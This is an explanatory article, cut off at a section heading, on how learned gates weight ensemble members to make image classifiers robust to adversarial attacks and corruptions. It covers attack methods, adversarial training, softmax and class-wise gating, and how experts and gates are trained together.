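# Learned gates that weight ensemble members for each input, and what they do for adversarial and corruption robustness

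## Ensembles, gates and what robustness means

An ensemble is a machine-learning system that combines the predictions of several models. Most ensembles apply the same fixed rule to every input. A mixture of experts is an ensemble that uses a gate, a function that sets how much the output of each model, or expert, counts for a given input. Researchers have used gates to try to build image classifiers (models that assign an image to one of a fixed list of classes) that keep working after somebody has tampered with an image, or after fog, a poor camera or compression has degraded it.

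### Three ways to combine classifiers

Suppose three classifiers are given a photograph of a deer in fog, and each assigns probabilities to deer, dog and horse that sum to 1. Classifier A was trained on sharp photographs, B on grainy ones and C on foggy ones.

| | Deer | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Classifier B | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Classifier C | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
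| Plain average | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

A majority vote gives dog, since A and B both rank it first. Averaging gives horse, which no classifier ranked first but all three gave a fairly high probability. A rule that detects the fog and puts most of its weight on C gives deer, the right answer. The same rule would have to favour A on a sharp photograph. Input-dependent weights can help when each model is good at a different kind of input and something in the input shows which kind it is. They can also hurt when the gate gets the kind wrong. If it had classified the foggy picture as sharp and put 0.8 on A and 0.1 on each of the others, the mixture would have given dog.

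In symbols, for experts $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and an input $x$, the mixture computes

$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,f_i(x),$$

where the gate supplies the weights $w_i(x)$, usually non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Plain averaging is the special case in which every weight is $1/n$ whatever the input. Under soft gating every expert gets some weight, as in the last row of the table. Under hard routing the gate picks one expert or a few and ignores the rest, which here would mean returning C's answer alone. Papers also call the gate a router, an aggregator or a mixing network.

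Learned gating goes back to work on committees of neural networks around 1991. *The Meta-Pi Network*, by Hampshire and Waibel, gated the decisions of speech modules that had each learned from one speaker. *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, introduced a procedure by which separate networks divide the training cases among themselves. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, Nowlan and Hinton (1991) explained that separate experts reduce the interference that occurs when a single network must learn different subtasks. On vowels from speakers outside the training set, their mixture had an error rate of 15.1%, compared with 23.3% for a single network.

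### Adversarial examples and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple explanation for why such inputs exist, which starts with a linear score, the sum of all pixel values times their weights. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\epsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With $m=0.01$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, the score rises by almost 1, although no value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack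 to work.

An attacker who could replace the whole image could fool any classifier, so researchers limit the change $\delta$ to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, requiring $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. The common choices of $p$ are 1, 2 and infinity (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*). The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*) used budgets of 0.03 for l-infinity, 0.5 for l2 and 12 for l1 on CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1.

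These budgets allow different kinds of changes. The l-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 0.03, but that change has an l1 norm of about 92, far over the l1 budget. The l1 budget lets the attacker move a dozen values from one end of their range to the other, which the l-infinity budget forbids. Robustness to one of these attacks is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of robustness to the other.

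Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies them by goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, which in a mixture includes the gate. A black-box attacker can only query the system or build the attack on a substitute model and hope it transfers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same seven-step attack on one CIFAR-10 network both ways. Accuracy was 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients and 64.2% when it used those of a separately trained copy. Results against black-box attackers can therefore make a defence look considerably more robust than it is.

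### How the attacks work

The simplest white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. Training a network means adjusting its parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$ that measures the error on input $x$ with true label $y$. FGSM leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise the loss, in a single step:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

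Every pixel value moves by the full budget in whichever direction makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget. For l-infinity, it clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. For l2, the step is the gradient scaled to a fixed length. The plain l1 step changes only one value at a time, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found it so inefficient that they designed a replacement that changes many values at once. Attackers often start from a random point inside the budget and repeat the run several times.

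Measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Mangal and colleagues point out that any such figure is probably only an upper bound on true robustness, because a better attack may exist that nobody has tried.

PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but the probability of the correct class then rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this on a published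 defence. Gradients that mislead an attack in this or other ways are called obfuscated gradients.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. FAB searches for a small change that alters the decision, and Square Attack is a black-box search that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. They proposed the suite as a minimal test for new defences. A defence with unusual parts, such as a gate, also needs an adaptive attack, which is designed specifically for that defence.

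### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images and $S$ is the set of changes that the budget allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images it produces. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, updates the parameters on the perturbed images, and repeats. Danskin's theorem justifies following the gradient at the worst-case input. Its conditions hold only roughly for deep networks, where PGD at best approximates the worst case, but the training loss still falls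 steadily.

The strength of the inner attack determines what the network learns. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large budget, the networks overfitted to FGSM and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also matters, since their smallest networks ended up predicting one class for every input when trained with PGD. A mixture has extra capacity because it contains several models, so a fair test of the gate has to compare the mixture with a model of similar size.

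### Corruptions

A corruption is damage to an input, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, that nobody optimised against the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) defines corruption robustness as the average accuracy $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}[P(f(c(x))=y)]$ over corruptions $c$ drawn from a set $C$. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst-case perturbation within a budget.

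The linear score from earlier shows how much the two can differ. Random noise pushes some terms of the sum up and others down, and on average the pushes cancel, whereas an attacker chooses every push to move the sum in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on noise would protect a classifier of handwritten digits against FGSM. A network trained with random noise of the same size as the attack misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

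### Clean, robust and union accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a stated set, and it cannot be calculated from the separate robust accuracies alone. For example, suppose a model classifies ten images, and an l-infinity attacker and an l1 attacker each try all ten.

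| Images | No attack | l-infinity attack | l1 attack | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 and 9 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% | 50% |

The last column counts an image as correct only if the model withstands both attacks, each applied separately. Accuracy is 70% under either attack but 50% under their union, because the attacks break different images. If both attacks had broken images 8 and 9, the union accuracy would also have been 70%. Tramèr and Boneh consider the union the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker can choose whichever attack works on a given image. Averaging accuracy over the two attacks would give 70% and hide the drop to 50%.

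### Why specialists are tempting

A model hardened against one type of perturbation is often weak against another. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity attacks and measured 50.7% accuracy under those attacks but 16.0% under l1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial two-class task to explain how such a conflict can arise. In this task, one input feature is strong and usually right, while many others are weak and informative only in combination. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists small l-infinity noise, but an l1 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on that feature and flip it. Adding up the weak features instead protects the classifier against the l1 attacker but leaves it vulnerable to l-infinity noise, which shifts all of them at once.

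Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on this task, every classifier has an average error of at least one half across suitably sized l-infinity and l1 attacks. A mixture that uses a gate to choose between the two classifiers is itself a classifier, so the proof covers it too. This limit may not apply to real images, so experiments are needed to measure how much a mixture can gain on them.

Robustness also comes with lower clean accuracy. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Models have improved since, but the gap remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models published up to 2024 with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under an l-infinity budget of 8/255 had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the best ordinary classifier had 99.5% clean accuracy.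 Part of that gap reflects differences in architecture. Bunzel could match 96 of the CIFAR-10 models under this budget with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and their clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. The robust model with clean accuracy closest to that of the best ordinary classifier, 4.27 points lower, was a hybrid of one robust and one ordinary classifier.

Tramèr and Boneh sketch an even simpler hybrid in a footnote. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a rule could send images with such pixels to an expert trained on rotations and all others to an expert trained on l-infinity noise. This is hard routing with a handwritten gate, and it would achieve the best possible average over the two attacks. However, an attacker who may combine them could rotate the image a little, so that the black edges send it to the rotation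 expert, and then add l-infinity noise, under which that expert's accuracy was 0.0% at the full budget.

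## How a gate turns one input into weights

A handwritten rule, like the test for black edges, works only if someone knows beforehand how the kinds of input differ. A learned gate replaces the rule with a trained network. For each input, the network computes one numerical score per expert, and a fixed formula converts the scores into weights.

### From scores to a prediction

The usual formula is the softmax. If the gate computes the scores $s_1(x),\dots,s_n(x)$ for $n$ experts, expert $i$ gets the weight

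$$w_i(x)=\frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{e^{s_1(x)}+\dots+e^{s_n(x)}}.$$

The exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0 (the common factor e^100 cancels). An expert whose score is one point higher than another's gets about 2.72 times the weight.

Suppose the gate computes the scores 2, 1 and 0 for a picture of a deer. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each expert computes its own class probabilities from the same picture, and the mixture averages these probabilities using the weights.

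| | Weight | Deer | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Expert 2 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Expert 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Mixture | | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Plain average | | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The weighted sum for deer is 0.67 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.10, or about 0.46. The mixture predicts deer, while plain averaging would predict dog. The weights add up to 1 for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data, so a softmax gate cannot indicate that no expert is suitable.

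Rastegar (2026) points out in *Soft-to-Hard Routing in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Models* that with two experts, the softmax reduces to a logistic function of the difference between their scores. The gate then needs only one output. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use such a gate to combine an accurate classifier with a robust one. Their gate computes a number $\alpha(x)$ between 0 and 1, and gives the robust classifier weight $\alpha(x)$ and the accurate one weight $1-\alpha(x)$.

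### What the gate takes as input

A gate can work directly on the pixels. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) flatten the image into a list of values and pass it through four fully connected layers with 1,024, 512, 128 and 9 units. The last layer has one unit for each of their nine experts. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gate has about 3.7 million parameters and uses each of them once. Every expert is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer convolutional network with about 11 million parameters, most of which it applies at many positions in the image. The gate therefore adds little to the total computation. But a fully connected layer has separate parameters for every pixel position, so the gate must learn what noise or fog looks like separately for each part of the picture.

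A convolutional gate avoids that problem but requires more computation. In *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the gate is a complete ResNet-18 whose output layer has one unit per expert. The experts are also ResNet-18s, so running a mixture of $m$ experts takes about as much computation as running $m+1$ ResNet-18s.

The gate can also reuse features that the experts have already computed. Pavlitska, Eisen and Zöllner (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation*, built mixtures that label every pixel of a traffic scene, with one expert trained on urban roads and another on highways. Their gate takes the joined internal features of both experts and needs only one convolutional and two fully connected layers. Bai and colleagues also feed the gate internal features, from two different depths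 of each classifier, but process them with a network based on ResNet-18. They adapted this design from a detector of adversarial examples because much of their gate's task is to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. In both systems, every expert must run at least as far as the layer that supplies the features before the gate can compute any weights.

A gate that works from the experts' final outputs can be even smaller. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defended variants of an 8-billion-parameter language model. Its gate takes 31 numbers, including the entropy of the first predicted token (how spread out the model's probabilities are), confidence estimates and whether the experts agree. The gate has one hidden layer of 512 units and about 18,000 parameters. But all three experts must process the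 question before the gate can choose one, so the choice saves no computation.

The gate's inputs also affect how well results carry over to real use. Five of the 31 numbers in that system identify the benchmark a question comes from. Another measures how far the meaning of the attacked text has shifted from the original, which a deployed system could not compute because it would never receive the original.

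### One weight per expert or one per class

The gates so far produce one weight per expert, which applies to all classes alike. That is a crude instrument if an expert is reliable for some classes and poor for others. A class-wise gate produces a weight for every pair of expert and class, so the mixture's output for class $c$ becomes

$$F_c(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_{i,c}(x)\,f_{i,c}(x).$$

Pavlitska and colleagues tried both the simple gate and the class-wise gate. With two experts and 38 classes, the simple gate has 2 outputs and the class-wise gate has 76, a negligible difference in computation.

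With class-wise weights, the mixed values may no longer add up to 1. Suppose the gate gives Expert 1 from the table above weights of 0.9 for deer, 0.2 for dog and 0.5 for horse, with the remainder going to Expert 2. The mixed values are 0.56, 0.62 and 0.10, which add up to 1.28, so the system has to rescale them or pass them through another softmax to get probabilities. The gate also gains more direct control over the answer. The two experts together favoured deer at the weights 0.67 and 0.24, but here dog wins because the gate takes the dog value mainly from the expert that rates dog highly. With one weight per expert, the mixed probability of a class always lies between the lowest and highest that any expert gave it, and the same weights apply to every class, whereas a class-wise gate can pick the high value for one class and the low value for another.

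### All experts, a few or one

Top-$k$ selection keeps only the $k$ highest scores and usually applies the softmax to those alone. In the worked example, $k=2$ drops Expert 3 and gives Experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27, which raises the probability of deer from 0.46 to 0.49. With $k=1$, or hard routing, the mixture returns Expert 1's probability of 0.60.

Selecting experts can save a lot of computation if the gate does not depend on their outputs. If a pixel-based gate picks one of nine experts, the other eight do not need to run. Meymani and Razavi-Far still chose soft gating and run all nine on every image, because smooth weights let gradients flow through the whole system during adversarial training.

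A temperature $\tau$ controls where the gate falls on the continuum between soft gating and hard routing. The gate divides all scores by $\tau$ before applying the softmax, so a low temperature increases the differences between scores and a high one reduces them. For the same three experts, with scores 2, 1 and 0, the resulting weights are as follows:

| Temperature | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Mixture's answer |
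|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 | Dog |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Deer |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Deer |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Deer |

As the temperature $\tau$ grows, the weights approach a plain average, and as it falls towards zero, they approach hard routing. *Is Temperature Sample Efficient for Softmax Gaussian Mixture of Experts?* (2024) describes a gate that uses this during training by first sending inputs to all experts and then gradually concentrating the weights on a few.

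How hard a gate is depends on the gap between the two highest scores as well as on the temperature. Rastegar shows that the experts other than the leader have a combined weight of at most $(n-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is that gap. In the example $\Delta$ is 1, so at $\tau=0.25$ the bound is 0.037 and the actual figure is 0.018. If the two highest scores were 2 and 1.9 instead, the same temperature would give weights of 0.60 and 0.40. A gate with a low temperature is therefore hard for inputs with a clear leader and soft for inputs near a tie. For regression with a squared loss, Rastegar concludes that the difference in average loss between a soft gate and its hard limit depends on how many inputs fall near such ties. The two gates also behave most differently at a tie, where a soft gate shifts gradually from one expert to the other as the input changes, while a hard gate switches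 at once, so a tiny change to the input can replace one expert's prediction with the other's.

Abouzaid and colleagues compared the two forms by training two gates of identical design, one to select a single expert (hard routing) and one to weight all three (soft gating). When the test questions contained misspellings and substituted words designed to mislead the model, hard routing reached 89.4% accuracy on a fact-checking dataset and soft gating reached 77.4%. On two of the other three datasets, they were within half a percentage point of each other. These figures exclude questions that the system refused to answer. Hard routing refused more of the fact-checking questions (81% against 70%), so its lead there could come partly from answering easier questions. None of the attacks targeted the gate.

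### Mixing logits or probabilities

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, then applies a softmax to turn the logits into probabilities. A mixture can take a weighted sum of either its experts' logits or their probabilities. The choice makes little difference when the experts are about equally confident, but it can decide the answer when one is wrong and extremely confident, even if the gate correctly gives 0.9 to a robust expert and only 0.1 to the one an attacker has fooled.

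| | Weight | Deer | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust expert's logits | 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Fooled expert's logits | 0.1 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Mixed logits | | 2.7 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Robust expert's probabilities | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Fooled expert's probabilities | 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed probabilities | | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The sum of logits gives dog, while the sum of probabilities gives deer. Logits have no upper limit, so at a weight of 0.1 the fooled expert decides the result whenever its logit for dog exceeds its logit for deer by more than 18. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so at the same weight the fooled expert can change the difference between two classes by at most 0.1, however confident it is. Bai and colleagues use this limit to explain why a robust classifier with more than half the weight can override an accurate but fragile one.

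Summing weighted logits is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric mean of the experts' probabilities and rescaling it, because $e^{\sum_i w_i z_i}=\prod_i (e^{z_i})^{w_i}$, where $z_i$ is expert $i$'s logit for a given class. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) combines its classifiers this way. In a product, one factor near zero is enough to give a class a low combined probability. The fooled expert gives deer a probability of about $e^{-40}$, and raising that to the power of the expert's weight, 0.1, still leaves a factor of only 0.018.

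Veselý and Jitaru use a known identity by which the geometric mean's cross-entropy loss equals the weighted average of the experts' losses minus a nonnegative term for their disagreement. The mixture's loss therefore never exceeds that average. This guarantee is weak under attack, when a single expert's loss can be large enough to make the average high. In the example, the weighted average loss is about 4.2, while mixing logits gives a loss of 2.3 and mixing probabilities gives 0.3.

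Experiments favour mixing either probabilities or logits, depending on what the experts are. With one ordinary and one adversarially trained ResNet-18, Bai and colleagues got a better balance of clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD by mixing probabilities. They then took the logarithm of the result, because attacks usually expect logits and an extra softmax could hide the gradient. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, found it crucial to average logits instead, but their networks classified unattacked data such as video and sound. *E-SMAD* (2026), a defence against adversarial examples, also averages logits, with equal weights, on the ground that they preserve how strongly each model favours a class. That argument is reasonable as long as no member can be wrong with extreme confidence, but a model without adversarial training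 can be.

Meymani and Razavi-Far sum logits, although one of their nine experts is first trained only on clean images. They later train all nine together on attacked images, which may limit the size of that expert's logits. Pavlitska and colleagues compute the weighted sum in their mixtures before the final softmax, but combine probabilities in their ensembles without a gate. A comparison between the two therefore reflects this difference as well as the effect of the gate.

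The scale of an expert's logits still has some effect when the gate mixes probabilities. Multiplying one classifier's logits by a positive constant leaves its own decisions unchanged, but *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that it can change which class has the highest average probability. For example, suppose two experts with equal weights have logits of (1, 0) and (0, 2) for two classes. The average probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57, so the second class wins. If the first expert's logits are five times as large, the averages become 0.56 and 0.44, and the first class wins. An expert's influence therefore depends on the scale of its logits as well as on its gate weight.

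### Fixed weights and unlearned rules

Learned weights do not have to depend on the input. Stacking, in its simplest linear form, records the experts' outputs on held-out examples, fits one set of weights that minimises the error of the combined output, and uses those weights for every later input. This form needs no gate at prediction time, and an attacker cannot shift its weights by changing the image.

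Fitted weights need not favour the best models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) studied combinations of language models and found that the weights depended more on how little a model's errors overlapped with those of the others than on its individual performance. Some weights were negative. A negative weight can help by cancelling an error that models share. For example, if model A's output is always too high by $u$ and model B's by $2u$, then $2A-B$ has no error, even though B is the worse model. A softmax gate cannot produce that combination, because its weights are never negative.

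Stacking cannot favour different experts on different inputs. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, expert A gives the right class a probability of 0.90 on sharp images and 0.05 on foggy ones, and expert B does the reverse. With a fixed weight $w$ on A, the mixture gives the right class $0.05+0.85w$ on sharp images and $0.90-0.85w$ on foggy ones. These add up to 0.95 for any $w$, so at least one is below one half, and the mixture misclassifies that kind of image. A gate that detects fog can reach 0.90 on both kinds by using A for sharp images and B for foggy ones. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) proves a related limit for fixed weights when nobody knows in advance how often each kind of data will occur. Its theorems concern generative models and changing proportions of data, not adversarial examples.

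Equal weights need no fitting. *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) considers them reasonable for similar models that perform about equally well but doubtful for varied ones, and specialised experts are varied by design. Veselý and Jitaru compared equal weights with a learned gate, using small networks on two image tasks and two tabular tasks without attacks. Equal weights did worse on all four. On photographs of house numbers, adding one gate improved the validation loss by about 20%. The experiment did not include fitted fixed weights, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from adapting to each input.

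A rule can also adapt to the input without any training. Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, measure how much the probabilities of several models disagree and send inputs with high disagreement to specialists. A simpler rule returns the most confident model's answer, but under attack it tends to select the wrong model. Bai and colleagues tested a standard classifier and a robust one under a 20-step PGD attack and measured the gap between each one's two highest class probabilities. The standard classifier was wrong on 99.9% of the images, with an average gap of 0.998 on its errors. The robust classifier's average gap was only 0.768 on the images it classified correctly.

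Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Synergy-of-Experts*, keep the rule of selecting the highest-scoring model but replace its confidence with a learned estimate. They object to voting because it shuts out a correct minority, so their system returns the answer of a single model. Each model has a second output, trained on adversarial examples to estimate the probability that the model assigns to the true class, and the system selects the model with the highest estimate. The selection rule is fixed, but the estimates are learned and depend on the input, so the system acts as a hard gate without a separate gating network.

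## Training the experts and the gate together

Whether the experts in a mixture specialize depends largely on the training loss. Jacobs and colleagues showed this in 1991 by comparing a loss that makes experts cooperate with one that makes them compete.

### Cooperating and competing experts

The obvious loss compares the target $y$ with the mixture's blended output:

$$E_{\text{blend}}=\Big\|y-\sum_i w_i f_i\Big\|^2 .$$

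The gradient of the blend's squared error with respect to expert $i$'s output is $-2w_i\,(y-\sum_j w_j f_j)$. Training therefore moves every expert's output in the direction that reduces the blend's error, whatever the expert's own error is. Suppose the target is 10, expert A outputs 10, expert B outputs 7, and both have weight 0.5. The blend is 8.5, so training raises both outputs and moves A away from the right answer to compensate for B. Training can stop with A at 11.5 and B at 8.5, where the blend is perfect and both experts are wrong. If the gate later gave A a weight of 0.9, the blend would be 11.2.

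Jacobs and colleagues instead treated the weights as probabilities with which the gate picks a single expert. The expected error is then $\sum_i w_i\|y-f_i\|^2$, and each expert has to produce the whole answer by itself. This loss worked, but they got better results with a third one:

$$E_{\text{mix}}=-\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\frac12\|y-f_i\|^2}.$$

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a model in which the gate picks one expert at random and the target equals that expert's output plus Gaussian noise. To find its gradient, write $q_i$ for the exponential term of expert $i$. The derivative of $q_i$ with respect to $f_i$ is $q_i(y-f_i)$, so the chain rule gives

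$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{mix}}}{\partial f_i}=-h_i\,(y-f_i),\qquad h_i=\frac{w_i q_i}{\sum_j w_j q_j}.$$

The factor $h_i$ is the expert's responsibility for the example. By Bayes' rule, it is the probability that expert $i$ produced the target, given both the input and the target, whereas $w_i$ is the gate's estimate from the input alone. If A outputs 9 and B outputs 7, with equal weights and a target of 10, the three losses push the two outputs upwards with the following strengths:

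| Loss | Push on A (error 1) | Push on B (error 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended output | 2 | 2 |
| Expected error | 1 | 3 |
| Log-mixture | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Training on the expected error changes the worse expert faster. With the log-mixture loss, A has a responsibility of 0.98, so A learns from this example and B hardly changes.

The gate learns from the same quantities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gate's score $s_i$ is $w_i-h_i$, so gradient descent raises the score of any expert whose responsibility exceeds its current weight. In the example, A's score rises in proportion to 0.48 and B's falls by the same amount. A then has a higher weight on similar inputs, which further increases its responsibility, while B learns mainly from examples on which A does badly. This feedback can turn a small initial difference into specialisation.

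Jacobs and colleagues observed this process in experts trained to classify four vowels spoken by 75 people, with each recording described by two frequencies. All the experts first moved towards the same compromise boundary, then separated as some concentrated on one pair of easily confused vowels and some on the other. Mixtures of four or eight linear experts classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, as did ordinary networks with about as many parameters. The mixtures took about 1,100 passes through the data to reach the target training error, while the ordinary networks took 2,200 to 2,400.

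The same distinction applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, depending on whether the mixture combines probabilities or logits. With probabilities, the loss is $-\log\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y)$, where $p_i(y)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives the true class. This has the form of the log-mixture loss, and each expert learns in proportion to $w_i\,p_i(y)/\sum_j w_j\,p_j(y)$. With summed logits, the gradient for expert $i$ is $w_i$ times the error in the mixture's probabilities, so all experts move in the same direction, as they do under the blended loss. Summing logits, as Meymani and Razavi-Far do, therefore does less to make the experts specialise.

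Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, replaced gradient descent with expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with missing information. Here the missing information is which expert should handle each example. The expectation step estimates this by computing every responsibility $h_i$ with the current parameters. The maximisation step refits each expert on all examples, weighted by its responsibilities, and refits the gate as a classifier whose targets are the responsibilities. Repeating the two steps never lowers the likelihood, though it may end at a local maximum. On a simulated robot arm, a tree of 16 experts converged in 35 passes through the data with a relative error of 0.10, while an ordinary network trained by backpropagation took 5,500 passes and reached 0.09. These averages exclude half of the ordinary network's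 ten runs, which failed to reach a reasonable error. The method is fast because the experts and gates are linear apart from a fixed output function, so they can be refitted with efficient procedures. Deep networks have no equivalent procedures, and the robust mixtures below all use gradient descent.

### Attacking the whole mixture during training

Adversarial training extends to a mixture by treating it as one model. With parameters $\theta_i$ for the experts and $\phi$ for the gate, the objective is

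$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x+\delta;\phi)\,f_i(x+\delta;\theta_i),\;y\Big)\Big].$$

The perturbation $\delta$ changes both the experts' outputs and the weights the gate assigns them, so at each PGD step the trainer backpropagates the mixture's loss to the pixels through the gate and all the experts. Xu and colleagues attack the whole mixture this way to avoid obfuscated gradients. Meymani and Razavi-Far do the same but vary the attack strength at random.

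It would be simpler to attack each expert separately and train the mixture on the results, but such attacks can miss the inputs that matter most. Suppose that, in a task with two classes, two experts assign the true class these probabilities under three perturbations of one image:

| Perturbation | Expert A | Expert B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst for A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worst for B | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
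| Moderately bad for both | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An attack on expert A finds the first perturbation, and an attack on expert B finds the second. A gate trained on these two learns to pick the expert that the attacker did not target, so the mixture looks robust. The third perturbation defeats the mixture whatever the weights are, but it never appears in training because it is not the worst case for either expert. Attacks on single experts are also computed without the gate, so they are not optimized to make it choose badly.

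*Learning from Peers* (2025) describes a similar weakness in ensembles without a gate. When each member trains against its own vulnerabilities, the ensemble as a whole remains vulnerable to attack. The paper's method instead trains the members on the loss of the whole ensemble, but gives each a separate optimiser because members that share one can receive conflicting updates.

Attacking the whole mixture takes a lot of compute. An attack with $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and backward passes through the gate and every expert, and the parameter update needs one more. With ten steps and nine experts, each batch takes 99 passes through an expert, compared with 11 for adversarial training of a single network the size of one expert.

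### Which parts to train, and when

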